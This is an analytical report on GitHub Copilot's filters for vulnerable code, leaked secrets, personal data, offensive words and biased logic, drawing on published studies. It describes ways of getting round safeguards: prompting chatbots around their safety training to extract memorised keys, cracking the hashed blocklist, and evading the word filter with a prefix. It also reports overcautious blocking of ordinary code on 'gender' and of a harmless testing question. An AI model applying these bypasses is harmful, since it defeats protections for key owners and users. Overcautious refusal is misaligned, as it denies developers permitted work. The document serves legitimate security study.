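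Copilot's vulnerable suggestions fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16 on the remaining SQL scenario, the page for leaving a mailing list. All of the improvement in SQL injection therefore comes from one of the three scenarios. A filter that reliably recognised the weakness should have helped with the other two as well, since they involve the same mistake.

### Code in real repositories

Other researchers have looked for Copilot's code in public projects. This avoids artificial prompts and measures the code that developers kept, which matters more. But a suggestion reaches a repository only if the filter lets it through, the developer accepts it, and it survives later editing and review. Repositories therefore contain no record of the suggestions that the filter dropped.

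This makes it impossible to infer what the filter did from the code in a repository. The earlier hypothetical filter reduced a fault rate of 10% to 3.4%, but an unfiltered model with a 3.4% fault rate would leave the same amount of faulty code.

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined 733 files containing code that developers had credited to an AI tool, 672 of them from Copilot. The researchers found the files by searching GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and reading the results. They scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool for its language, checked the warnings by hand, and found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files. According to Majdinasab and colleagues, an earlier version of the study put the overall share at about 36%.

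The three types of weakness that GitHub had named made up only about 12% of the 628 weaknesses that Fu and colleagues found. The filter may have removed most weaknesses of these types, or they may never have been common. Most of the code dates from 2022 and 2023, so it includes code from before and after the filter was introduced, and the published results do not separate the two.

Many of the weaknesses are also less serious than the overall percentage suggests. The most common, at 18% of the total, was the use of predictable random numbers. An attacker can exploit these if a website uses them for password-reset links, but they are harmless in a dice game. Fu and colleagues found this weakness particularly often in game code. Their count also includes dead code, which never runs, and functions called with the wrong number of arguments.

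Fu and colleagues then tested whether Copilot's chat feature could repair 295 of these weaknesses. It fixed 19% with the standard repair command and 55% when they pasted in the scanners' warnings. With the warnings, it fixed all 12 hard-coded passwords but none of the 15 cases of operating-system command injection. A tool that detects a weakness can therefore sometimes get the model to fix the suggestion instead of discarding it, though this works least well for some of the most dangerous kinds of weakness.

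In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) studied more files than Fu and colleagues, but fewer from Copilot. They collected 7,703 files that credited an AI tool as of February 2024, and more than 90% of their data came from ChatGPT. They analysed 334 Copilot files and found a weakness in 18.5% of the Python ones. This is well below the 29.5% that Fu and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that Copilot had improved, because Schreiber and Tippe used only CodeQL, while Fu and colleagues counted a file if either of two tools found a real weakness.

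Schreiber and Tippe also treated all code below the comment that mentioned the tool as AI-generated. The first weakness typically appeared 43 lines below that comment, and much further down in some files, so a person may have been writing the code again by then. Developers who credit Copilot in a comment are probably not typical, and the researchers suspect that students and beginners are over-represented.

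In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified AI-written code by searching the records of commits, or saved sets of changes, for names and addresses that AI tools leave there. They found 302,600 such commits, 118,012 of them from Copilot. They scanned the code before and after each commit to separate new problems from those already in the file. Across the five tools in the study, 89% of the problems concerned style and maintainability rather than bugs or security weaknesses. About 23% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the project.

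Accepting an inline completion does not normally leave a tool's name in a commit, so most of the Copilot commits probably come from its agent and provide little evidence about a filter on completions. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) has the same limitation. It covers 675 proposed changes, 282 of them from Copilot. In the Copilot changes that projects accepted, a scanner mainly found cross-site scripting and path traversal. Path traversal is one of the filter's named targets, but GitHub announced the filter for completions, not for complete changes by an agent.

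Automatic scans of real projects can also overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Copilot commit that ran a system command through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This lets an attacker inject commands if the command includes user input, but here the command was fixed text, so an attacker had no way to inject anything. A later commit removed the pattern anyway, which was sensible because someone might have added user input later.

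Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to do without labels by building a detector for AI-written code. They applied it to the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. On a test set that was half AI code and half human code, the detector was right 72% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly attributed about 29% of the human files to AI, so it would report a project with no AI code as about 29% AI-written. Its estimates for real projects ranged from 25% to 45%, depending on the language.

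The human code in that test set was from 2008 to 2010, so the test does not show how well the detector can tell AI code from modern human code. Wang and colleagues report that vulnerabilities in AI and human code were about equally severe, but a detector that sorted much of the code at random would also produce that result. The detector also does not identify which tool wrote the code, so the study cannot measure the effect of Copilot's filter.

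### What people still cite

The 2023 test is still a standard reference for Copilot's security. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites the test's finding that the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also puts the share at about 27%. It says the test covered Python, C and Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, but only the 2021 test covered all three.

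GitHub has since changed the completion model at least twice, so the 27% does not describe the current one. Both groups published their scenarios, so anyone could easily run them on the current version. A low rate would be good news for developers, but it might also mean that the scenarios were in the training data. It would still not measure how much the filter contributed.

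## Blocking passwords and keys in suggestions

A completion model can cause two kinds of harm when it suggests a password or an access key. It may reproduce a real secret memorised from public code, which a stranger could use to read someone's data or run up charges on their account. It may also make up a secret, which gives no access to anything but shows the developer a hard-coded credential (CWE-798). If the developer follows the pattern and puts a real key there, anyone who can read the code can use that key.

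GitHub found 39 million leaked secrets in 2024 and reports that well-meaning developers often expose secrets on purpose because doing so is convenient at the time.

### What GitHub's filter cuts

Salva describes a rule under which the proxy truncates responses that contain identifiers such as email addresses, GitHub URLs, IP addresses and hard-coded credentials. The vulnerability filter, however, drops the whole suggestion when it finds a credential. Salva does not explain how the two rules interact or how the proxy recognises a credential.

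Truncation does more for the owner of a memorised key than for the developer's habits. Suppose the model writes these two lines for Stripe, an online payment company:

```
stripe.api_key = "sk_test_..."
charge = stripe.Charge.create(amount=500, currency="usd")
```

If the filter cuts the text where the key starts, the developer loses the second line and is left with `stripe.api_key = "`. The natural way to finish that line is to paste in a key. Safer code would read the key from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, but a filter that only removes text can't write that code.

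GitHub has presumably made exceptions to the rules for addresses. The IP address 127.0.0.1, which means "this computer", appears in many examples of server code, and Go programs often import libraries by addresses that begin with `github.com`. Copilot would be nearly useless for some routine tasks if it stopped at every one of these.

### How a detector recognises a secret

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, used four checks to decide whether a string looked like a real key. They needed the checks to measure leaks, but point out that a vendor could also run them on a model's output.

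1. The format check looks for a known shape. An access key ID from Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, consists of `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits.
2. The entropy check rejects strings that are not random enough.
3. The pattern check rejects runs such as `AAAA`, `ABCD` and `DCBA`, and short groups of characters that repeat.
4. The word check rejects strings that contain a common English word of four or more letters. The word it caught most often was "EXAMPLE".

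Entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are. If p(x) is the share of the string that consists of the character x, then

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Huang and colleagues give the example `AKIAXXXXXXXXXXXXBBBB`. The check ignores the fixed `AKIA`, which leaves 12 Xs and 4 Bs:

H = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits per character

The Copilot suggestions that passed the format check averaged 4.46 bits of entropy, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The entropy check rejected any suggestion more than three standard deviations below the average, which put the cut-off at 2.34 bits.

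Entropy does not depend on the order of the characters. The string `ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOP` scores 4 bits, the maximum for 16 characters, because no letter repeats. A detector therefore needs the pattern check as well.

These methods suit keys from large providers, because those keys have recognisable formats. In a hand-checked sample, an average of 99.2% of the strings that matched the formats were of the right type. Ordinary passwords are much harder to detect. The words "password" and "username" both score 2.75 bits, so they pass the entropy check, and neither has a format to match. A detector has to look at the surrounding code to tell whether such a word is somebody's password.

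### Nine hundred files with a key removed

For each of 18 types of key, Huang and colleagues collected 50 public GitHub files that contained a key of that type. They deleted the key and the rest of its line, removed any other keys they could detect in the file, and asked each tool to fill the gap. They tested Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer between July 15 and August 1, 2023, with the public-code filters off. Copilot returned up to ten suggestions per file and CodeWhisperer returned one. In early 2024 they gave the same files to two open code models and two chatbots.

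They called a suggestion plausible if it passed all four checks, then searched GitHub for the plausible ones.

| Tool | Suggestions | Plausible keys | Found on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 (33%) | 200 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 (18%) | 18 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 (52%) | 24 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 (74%) | 11 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 (81%) | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 (27%) | 4 |

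These rates apply to files in which a programmer had already hard-coded a key, so rates should be lower in ordinary use. When the researchers wrote their own short prompts, 13% of Copilot's suggestions were plausible keys. The chatbots' results are not directly comparable either, because the researchers told the chatbots how the key began and how long it should be, partly to get around their safety training. A plain request to output only the missing string was enough to get around it.

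Huang and colleagues treated a key as memorised if it appeared on GitHub, since a random string is very unlikely to match an existing key. Of Copilot's 200 memorised keys, 103 were keys the researchers had just deleted from the file. The other 97 came from elsewhere, so Copilot had put one person's key into another person's code.

All 200 were still on public GitHub, where anyone could have found them with the same search. A completion model adds more danger when an owner has deleted a key from a repository without cancelling it, because the model may still reproduce the key. GitHub's search covers only the current main version of each project, so it would miss a deleted key, and the researchers could not distinguish that key from an invented one.

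The researchers tried to use only three types of key, all for testing payments without real money. Two keys worked, both of them examples from Stripe's own documentation, and five of the six tools suggested the same one. This fits Ziegler's finding that Copilot recited only widely copied passages, since programmers copy a documentation key into thousands of projects, while a private key may appear in only one. The test therefore produced no working key that its owner would have wanted to hide, but the researchers deliberately did not try the sensitive types.

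A filter's precision also depends heavily on its purpose. A filter that dropped all 2,702 plausible keys would have a precision of about 7% if it were meant only to stop memorised keys. If it were also meant to discourage hard-coding, almost every removal would be correct. Dropping an invented key does little harm in either case, because the key doesn't work and the developer would have to replace it.

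### Which keys the tools wrote

The share of plausible keys varied enormously by type. The table gives eight of the 18.

| Type of key | Copilot, first suggestion | Copilot, all suggestions | CodeWhisperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtrans test server key | 90% | 82% | 2% |
| Alibaba Cloud access key ID | 86% | 76% | 22% |
| Stripe test key | 84% | 67% | 65% |
| Google API key | 76% | 63% | 74% |
| GitHub personal access token | 45% | 27% | 34% |
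| Stripe live key | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Slack API token | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| AWS access key ID | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Copilot completed Stripe test keys about eight times as often as live keys, although the two have the same length, use the same characters and differ only in their prefix, `sk_test_` or `sk_live_`. The training data is a more likely cause than GitHub's filter blocking live keys, because CodeWhisperer showed the same gap without going through that filter. Live keys can move real money, so programmers have more reason to remove them before publishing their code.

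The checks may partly explain the low figure for AWS. The standard sample key in AWS's documentation ends in "EXAMPLE", so the word check would reject it whenever a tool reproduced it.

Copilot's first suggestion was a plausible key 46% of the time, averaged over all 18 types, compared with 33% for all its suggestions. Developers see the first suggestion most often, so the 33% figure understates how often they would have seen a plausible key in these files.

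### The same test with public-code blocking on

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with the tools set to block suggestions that match public code. CodeWhisperer produced 130 plausible keys, up from 129. The Copilot figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published rates.

| Copilot | Blocking off | Blocking on |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 8,127 | about 4,800 |
| Plausible keys | 2,702 | 1,396 |
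| Share of suggestions that were plausible keys | 33% | 29% |
| Plausible keys found on GitHub | 200 | about 70 |

The number of plausible keys fell by 48%, but their share of all suggestions fell only slightly, because the filter also removed many suggestions that contained no key. The share matters more to a developer who looks at one suggestion at a time. An attacker trying to collect as many keys as possible would care about the number.

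Memorised keys fell substantially, from 200 to about 70, with a filter that was not designed to catch them. The published rates are rounded, so the second figure could be anywhere from 56 to 84. Huang and colleagues describe the drop as small, but they compare memorised keys as a share of plausible ones, a share that fell from about 7% to 5%. This understates the drop because the number of plausible keys had itself fallen by half. Even as a share of all suggestions, memorised keys fell from 2.5% to about 1.5%.

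The filter probably helped more in this test than it would in normal use, because it checks a suggestion together with the surrounding code, and the test took that code straight from public GitHub files. A developer's own project would give it much less to match.

It is less clear why the filter removed so many invented keys. The number of keys not found on GitHub fell from 2,502 to about 1,330. An exact search for text that includes an invented key should find nothing, so the filter may have accepted near matches or matched other lines of the same suggestion. Copilot may also return fewer alternatives when blocking is on.

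### Why the credential filter did not stop them

In 2023, five months after GitHub announced its filter for hard-coded credentials, Huang and colleagues tested Copilot and found 2,702 plausible hard-coded credentials. Majdinasab and colleagues, also testing in 2023, found none in the scenarios meant to elicit them.

The position of the cursor probably explains much of the difference. Majdinasab and colleagues gave Copilot short programming tasks, which it could complete without writing a credential. In the other test, the cursor was where a key belonged, in a file whose author had hard-coded one. Copilot still sometimes avoided hard-coding a key by writing code such as `os.environ.get('SLACK_TOKEN')`, which reads the key from an environment variable.

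When Copilot writes a whole line such as `password = "..."`, the variable name shows what the string is for. In Huang and colleagues' files, the name was already in the prompt and Copilot had to fill in only the string, so the filter may not have seen the name. A filter that examined only the suggestion would have had to recognise the key by its format.

The two groups also counted different things. Majdinasab and colleagues relied on CodeQL, while Huang and colleagues counted any string with the right format. GitHub may also have introduced the rule about truncating identifiers only after July 2023.

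The filter can't have caught most kinds of key reliably. Copilot could have returned 9,000 suggestions, ten for each of 900 files. Even if every missing or implausible suggestion had contained a key that the filter removed, the filter would have caught only 70% of the keys. The real share must be lower, since some of those suggestions were variable names or calls to environment variables. This calculation leaves out any suggestions that Copilot dropped and then replaced.

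No published study appears to have repeated the test on a recent version of Copilot.

### Personal data

Email and IP addresses are on GitHub's list because a model can memorise personal details as well as keys. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) looked for such details in Codex's output. To elicit personal information, they wrote 512 prompts, such as a database command for adding an address or a comment reading "email address of Robert", and collected five responses to each.

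The researchers narrowed down the 2,560 responses in three steps. A statistical test based on the model's confidence left 1,443 that might have come from the training data. Of these, 124 contained text that appeared between 1 and 100 times on GitHub, a range chosen to exclude common phrases. Two of the researchers then read the 124 and judged 43 to be privacy leaks.

Niu and colleagues found that about 8% of prompts led Codex to leak private details. Leaks appeared in 1.7% of responses, which is closer to the chance that a single suggestion contains one. The researchers did not count details that had disappeared from GitHub since Codex was trained.

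Only 13 of the 43 leaks were about the person named in the prompt. The other 30 revealed details about someone else, often a person in the same file. Niu and colleagues attribute this to a filter that blocks exact copies. That seems doubtful, because they called Codex directly rather than through Copilot, so GitHub's public-code filter probably did not apply. Even without a filter, a model that has seen a list of customers can easily continue with the wrong one.

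Some of the indirect leaks may also be coincidences. Fourteen were dates of birth, which are much more likely than random keys to match something on GitHub by chance.

GitHub's list of identifiers would cover only a minority of these leaks:

| Type of leak | Number | On GitHub's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 9 | Yes |
| Passwords and private keys | 3 | Yes |
| Dates of birth | 15 | No |
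| Phone numbers | 6 | No |
| Medical details | 4 | No |
| Street addresses | 2 | No |
| Other | 4 | No |

GitHub gives its list as examples, so the filter may cover more. But a date of birth looks like any other date, and a diagnosis is an ordinary word, so no format check can block them without also blocking a great deal of harmless code.

The prompt also made a large difference. The line `account.password = "` almost always produced an empty string or a dummy password. Adding one letter after the quotation mark raised the chance of an apparent leak from about 0.1% to 26%. Niu and colleagues sent their results to GitHub, which pointed to its procedure for removing private content from repositories but did not respond to the concern about Copilot.

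### Newer detectors

Newer detectors try to recognise secrets that have no fixed format. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (September 2026) indicates how common such secrets are. The company scanned The Stack v3, a collection of 224 million public repositories for training AI models, and tried each credential on the service that had issued it. It found that 543,699 still worked. The typical working credential had been public for more than two years, and 51.8% had a form that GitHub's push protection, which blocks secrets as developers upload code, does not recognise.

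GitGuardian, another company that sells secret scanning, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that more than 64% of a set of secrets were still valid about four years after they leaked. Both vendors benefit if the problem looks large. Still, if even a fraction of old secrets work, a model can do harm today by suggesting one it memorised years ago.

GitHub first used a large language model to look for ordinary passwords in repositories. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that such a model can use context that conventional methods cannot, and says the feature was generally released in October 2024. False alarms remained a problem, and GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a later step in which a language model checks the context of a suspected secret before GitHub raises an alert.

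In October 2026 GitHub replaced the large model it used to detect secrets in code with a small classifier. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a two-stage process. Format rules first pick out strings that might be credentials. A version of ModernBERT, a model that classifies text instead of writing it, then uses the file path, variable names and surrounding code to score how likely each string is to be a real secret. The string `changeme` might get a low score in a tutorial and a high one in the settings file of a working server.

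The training data combined real secrets, false alarms and invented examples of difficult cases, such as checksums and sample passwords in documentation. The new system cut the typical scanning time by 86% and the cost of running the model by more than 98%. *GitHub's model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026) reports an 11.5% rise in "weighted acceptance", a measure of quality that cannot be converted into precision or recall.

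GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) lists three uses for the classifier: alerts on code already in a repository, push protection, and a security review that developers can request from Copilot. It does not list inline completion, so a developer who accepts a hard-coded key may get a warning only when pushing the code, and only if the organisation has push protection. That warning comes late, but push protection also covers keys that the developer typed or pasted, which a filter on suggestions never checks.

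The design might also suit completions, since the classifier is fast and the proxy already has the code around the cursor. But it would not distinguish memorised keys from invented ones, because a convincing fake in realistic surrounding code looks just like a real key.

Test scores can overstate how well detectors of this kind work. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found duplicate examples in a widely used collection of hard-coded secrets. When copies of an example are in both the training and the test data, a detector can score well by memorizing it. GitHub tried to avoid this by not dividing examples from the same repository, or with the same string, between training and test data.

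Simple rules can also miss keys in a standard format. Many scanners ignore a match if a letter or digit comes directly before it, since it may be part of a longer string. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) found that such rules miss live secrets in real repositories. For example, in the text `\nAKIA...`, `\n` is the code for a new line, but a scanner may read the `n` as part of the same string and skip the key. Huang and colleagues used a similar rule, so their counts may be slightly too low.

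The probabilities a model assigns to each token offer a way to tell memorised keys from invented ones. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones, all generated by the open model StarCoder2. After the first few tokens, the probabilities were usually high and steady for real keys, and lower and more scattered for invented ones.

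Nie and colleagues used this difference to steer five open models towards real keys. They extracted 1,076, compared with 230 using Huang and colleagues' method, which suggests that the earlier test missed much of what the models had memorised. Copilot's users cannot see these probabilities, but a vendor that runs its own model could use them to block memorised keys. Such a filter would still let invented keys through, so it would not reduce hard-coding.

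## Blocking offensive words in prompts and suggestions

Public repositories contain slurs, crude jokes and abusive comments, and a completion model trained on them can generate similar text. GitHub's offensive-content filter is meant to prevent this. It checks the prompt as well as the suggestion, so it can block a request before the model generates anything.

### What GitHub checks for

Besides hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm, GitHub does not want Copilot to engage with "model baiting", vulgar language or questions unrelated to programming, according to Salva. Microsoft describes the check on prompts more broadly, saying it also filters out personal data such as names, addresses and identification numbers. Applied strictly, this rule would make Copilot hard to use on any file that contains sample customer data.

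GitHub's application card for Copilot's chat says that chat "may include" a content filter "at times", which is vaguer than the card for inline suggestions. GitHub also warns in both cards that when Copilot describes a set of code changes, it may repeat offensive terms from them. Developers sometimes need this, since describing a change that removes an insult from a program may require mentioning the insult.

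GitHub's safety tests of new completion models also cover "hate and unfairness", and AI-assisted annotators score the responses. GitHub does not publish the scores or the filter's precision or recall, and no outside study appears to have measured them.

### The 2021 word list

More is known about an early version of the filter because it was reverse-engineered by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University computer scientist who had also worked on the 2021 security test by Pearce and colleagues. NYU's *Banned* reports that Copilot contained a coded list of 1,170 words, which it used to block both prompts and suggestions. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

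GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a number calculated from its letters, presumably so that the software would not contain a readable list of slurs. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published code for recovering the words with John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The code shows how the hash worked. The calculation starts with h = 352,960,512 and updates h for each character c in the word:

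h ← (33 × h) ⊕ c

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The calculation keeps only the last 32 bits of the result. The word "copilot" becomes `e2ff5182` in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.

A hash can't be reversed to a single string, because many strings share each hash. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters and only 4.3 billion possible hashes, or roughly 49 strings per hash. But most of those strings are gibberish, so an attacker can hash every word in a dictionary and see which hashes are on the list. If the hashes were evenly spread, a dictionary of 200,000 words would produce only about 0.05 chance matches with the list's 1,170 entries, so a dictionary word that matches is almost certainly the blocked word.

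The same arithmetic shows that the hashing caused very few false blocks. An unlisted word had about a one in 3.7 million chance of accidentally matching an entry. When harmless code triggered the filter, the cause was far more likely to be a word GitHub had listed than an accidental match.

A list like this also misses any spelling that is not on it. Changing "copilot" to "copilos" changes the hash to `e2ff5185`, which no longer matches.

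### Completions that stop at "gender"

In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, an archived discussion on GitHub's forum, users complain that completions stop in code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". The person who opened the discussion attributed this to a hard-coded list of banned words and reported it as a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Another user, who worked in fashion, pointed out that age and gender are basic categories in that industry and have nothing to do with politics.

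The opening post describes Copilot "shutting down" on most of the affected files. A check on prompts would explain how one word can have this effect. If the filter rejects a prompt because the surrounding code contains `gender`, Copilot will return nothing for a nearby line that calculates a delivery date. A filter that checked only suggestions would block those containing the word but allow others in the same file.

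One reply suggests adding `x_` to the front of a word to get around such bugs. This would work against a filter like the 2021 list if the filter treats `x_gender` as a single word, because `x_gender` and `gender` have different hashes, but a medical database would then have a column called `x_gender`.

No comment in the archived discussion is identifiably from GitHub. But in a product FAQ from January of that year, GitHub (2024) said that Copilot's filters were partly meant "to avoid synthesizing suggestions in sensitive contexts". This makes it more likely that GitHub intended Copilot to stop near certain subjects, though perhaps not in an ordinary form field. In the same answer, GitHub said it was working on detecting offensive output "more intelligently".

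It is not clear whether completions still stop at these words. The archived discussion has no date, and users elsewhere disagree. Some found that completions failed on the word "gender" while chat wrote similar code, and others had no trouble with either. GitHub has since replaced the completion model, but the filter may not have changed.

A missing suggestion is also weak evidence of blocking, because completion tools hold back suggestions for many other reasons. A better test would be to take a few hundred files with a `gender` field, make copies with the field renamed to `postcode`, and compare how often Copilot returns nothing for each set. No such test appears to have been published at that scale.

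Chat at least shows the user a message when something has been blocked, but the message may not help. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024) describes a developer who asked Copilot about the difference between `TestInitialize` and `ClassInitialize`, two labels for set-up code in Microsoft's testing tools. Code labelled `TestInitialize` runs before every test, while code labelled `ClassInitialize` runs once before a whole group of tests. Copilot replied that it had redacted the response "to meet Responsible AI policies".

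At the time, this was the most upvoted open issue about Visual Studio on Microsoft's feedback site. Microsoft merged it with complaints about responses blocked for matching public code, so the wrong filter may have been triggered or the wrong message displayed. The developer asked for a more specific explanation, perhaps with a link. According to Visual Studio Magazine, Microsoft still listed the issue as "under investigation" in December 2024.

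### Word lists and classifiers

The main alternative to a word list is a classifier, a model that scores a whole passage and can take the surrounding text into account. The table shows how each would probably handle some difficult cases.

| Text | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A `gender` field in a patient record | Blocks it if "gender" is listed | Should allow it |
| A slur with one letter changed | Misses it unless that spelling is listed | May catch it |
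| A comment that insults someone in everyday words | Misses it | May catch it |
| A list of slurs inside a moderation tool | Blocks it | May block it |
| A function that pays women less | Blocks it only if it contains a listed word | Probably allows it |

Code for moderation tools is difficult for both blocklists and classifiers. A program that removes abuse from a forum may need a file full of abusive words, and its tests need realistic insults. A classifier has to distinguish code that deals with abuse from text that is itself abusive. Blocking the text is the cautious choice, but it gives developers of moderation tools less help than other developers get.

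Offensive suggestions are probably rare in ordinary code, which lowers the precision of both word lists and classifiers. Suppose that, out of a million suggestions, 20 are offensive and 1,000 use a listed word innocently. A word list that catches 15 of the 20 and blocks all 1,000 innocent ones has a precision of 1.5%. A classifier that catches the same 15 but blocks only 50 innocent ones has a precision of 23%.

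Even at a low rate, such as a thousand in a million, false blocks would be unevenly spread. Most developers would never see one, but someone building a hospital admissions form might lose a large share of the suggestions for that file.

A word list takes almost no time to search, and anyone who can read it can find the entry that blocked something and delete it. A classifier's mistakes are harder to trace, and fixing one may require collecting more examples and retraining. A classifier can still be fast enough, since Microsoft designed its vulnerability detector for unfinished code to return a result in milliseconds.

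GitHub does not say which method Copilot uses now. The relevance test is probably a classifier, because no list of words could separate programming questions from everything else. GitHub could also combine the two methods, using a list to flag possible problems and a classifier to make the decision. Its secret scanner uses format rules and a small model in the same way.

### Unfair code in ordinary words

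Code can discriminate without containing any offensive language. This invented function sets a new employee's pay:

```
def starting_salary(role, sex):
    base = BASE_PAY[role]
    return base if sex == "male" else 0.9 * base
```

A model might suggest a salary function that, for an analyst with a base pay of 50,000, returns 50,000 for a man and 45,000 for a woman. The code contains no hate speech, violence or sexual content, and it is plainly about programming. It would also pass the other filters, since it has no security fault or secret and need not match any public code. A word list that included "sex" would block it, but would also block a fair salary function with the same inputs.

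*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of bias. Let f be the function, p a protected attribute such as sex, p′ a different value of that attribute, and np all the other inputs. The function is biased if

f(np, p) ≠ f(np, p′)

and the attribute should not logically affect the result. A tester can check the first condition by running the function twice and changing only the protected attribute. The salary function fails immediately.

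Someone still has to judge the second condition. For example, software that interprets blood tests should use different normal ranges for men and women, and removing that difference could harm patients. The definition also misses indirect discrimination. A function that lowers pay for every career break treats a man and a woman with the same history alike, but it may still reduce women's pay more on average.

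Studies have found bias of this kind in code from many models. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) summarises earlier work, including tests in which models wrote code around a `Person` class with demographic attributes. The code in these studies reflected biases about ethnicity, age, region, gender, education and employment status. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) gives the example of a function that scores job candidates and adds points for gender instead of relying on grades or skills.

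How often bias appears depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with three datasets, treating each attribute in turn as protected and counting the functions that showed bias on it. The function had to take every attribute in the dataset as an input in one condition, while the model could choose which attributes to use in the other.

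When the model had to use every attribute, the bias scores for the Adult dataset, which comes from US census records, were high for age, sex and marital status. They were close to zero for region and race, with a published score of 0.00 for race. When the model could choose which attributes to use, bias on sex fell significantly and bias on the other attributes fell or stayed the same, but the functions still showed some bias overall.

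The scores from the first condition need careful interpretation. Requiring `sex` as an input pushes the model to use it, and treating every attribute as protected can count reasonable uses, such as age in a pension calculation, as bias. But this condition may match code completion more closely. A developer who types `def score(age, sex, skills):` has already chosen the inputs, and the model has to write a plausible body for them. If other functions in the file treat men and women differently, a model that imitates its context is likely to do the same.

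An output filter could look for functions that use a protected attribute, but it would flag the blood-test software along with the salary function. Running the code with different values of that attribute would be more informative. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* describes Solar, a tool that uses generated test cases to find and reduce social bias. These tests need a function that runs, so they can't check a half-written line at the cursor. The paper also proposes catching bias in a model's written reasoning before the model produces the code, but a completion model with a fraction of a second to respond has little time to write out its reasoning.

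A filter that checks one suggestion at a time would miss some kinds of unfairness, even if it understood each suggestion perfectly. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* examines whether models write different code for different developers when the task is purely technical. If one group of developers received slightly worse sorting functions than another, each function could look harmless, and the difference would show up only in a comparison across many users.

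GitHub acknowledges on Copilot's application card that the tool can perpetuate biases in its training data. GitHub advises particular care with software for decisions about employment, housing, healthcare and education, and tells customers to make sure that the people affected can understand and appeal those decisions. The card does not list a filter for discriminatory logic, so developers have to check for it themselves.

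## Meta's CodeShield and GitHub's scans of agent-written code

GitHub does not publish the rules or error rates of Copilot's vulnerability filter. Meta's open-source filter, CodeShield, and the scans GitHub runs on code from Copilot cloud agent are easier to inspect. The scans include CodeQL, which cannot run on inline completions.

### CodeShield's rules

CodeShield relies on the Insecure Code Detector. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) described the detector as a set of 189 rules covering 50 CWE weakness types in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. Some rules are regular expressions, which match patterns in plain text. Others match patterns in the structure of the code, using Semgrep or Weggli, a tool for C and C++. Meta designed the detector to work on incomplete code that a compiler would reject.

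The rules look for insecure habits, whether or not an attacker could exploit them in a particular program. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) illustrates the detector with a regular expression for calls to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. These two calls appear in a test program in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a later paper from Meta:

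```
strcpy(buffer2, "BBBB");
strcpy(buffer1, content.c_str());
```

Each buffer holds 32 bytes. The first call copies four letters and an end marker, which always fit. The second copies whatever the user typed, so a long input overwrites neighbouring memory. A pattern for `strcpy` matches both calls, and Meta would count both as correct detections. A developer who wanted warnings only about exploitable faults would call the first a false alarm.

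A tool that uses CodeShield can drop flagged code or show it with a warning. Meta released the filter with Llama 3 in 2024 and later added it to LlamaFirewall, a toolkit for protecting AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) reports that Meta uses the toolkit in production. A developer who can write a regular expression can add checks to it.

### Two tiers and their speed

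CodeShield scans code in two tiers to save time. The first tier runs quick pattern matching on everything. If it finds something suspicious, the second tier runs a fuller static analysis. The second tier can therefore correct the first tier's false alarms, but it never examines code that the first tier has passed.

According to Meta's documentation for *CodeShield*, the first tier resolves about 90% of inputs, typically in under 70 milliseconds. The other 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds. In its description of an earlier release on PyPI, Meta says that the first tier handles more than 98% of traffic and that nine out of ten of the remaining scans finish within 450 milliseconds. Meta doesn't explain the difference, which could come from new rules or a different mix of code.

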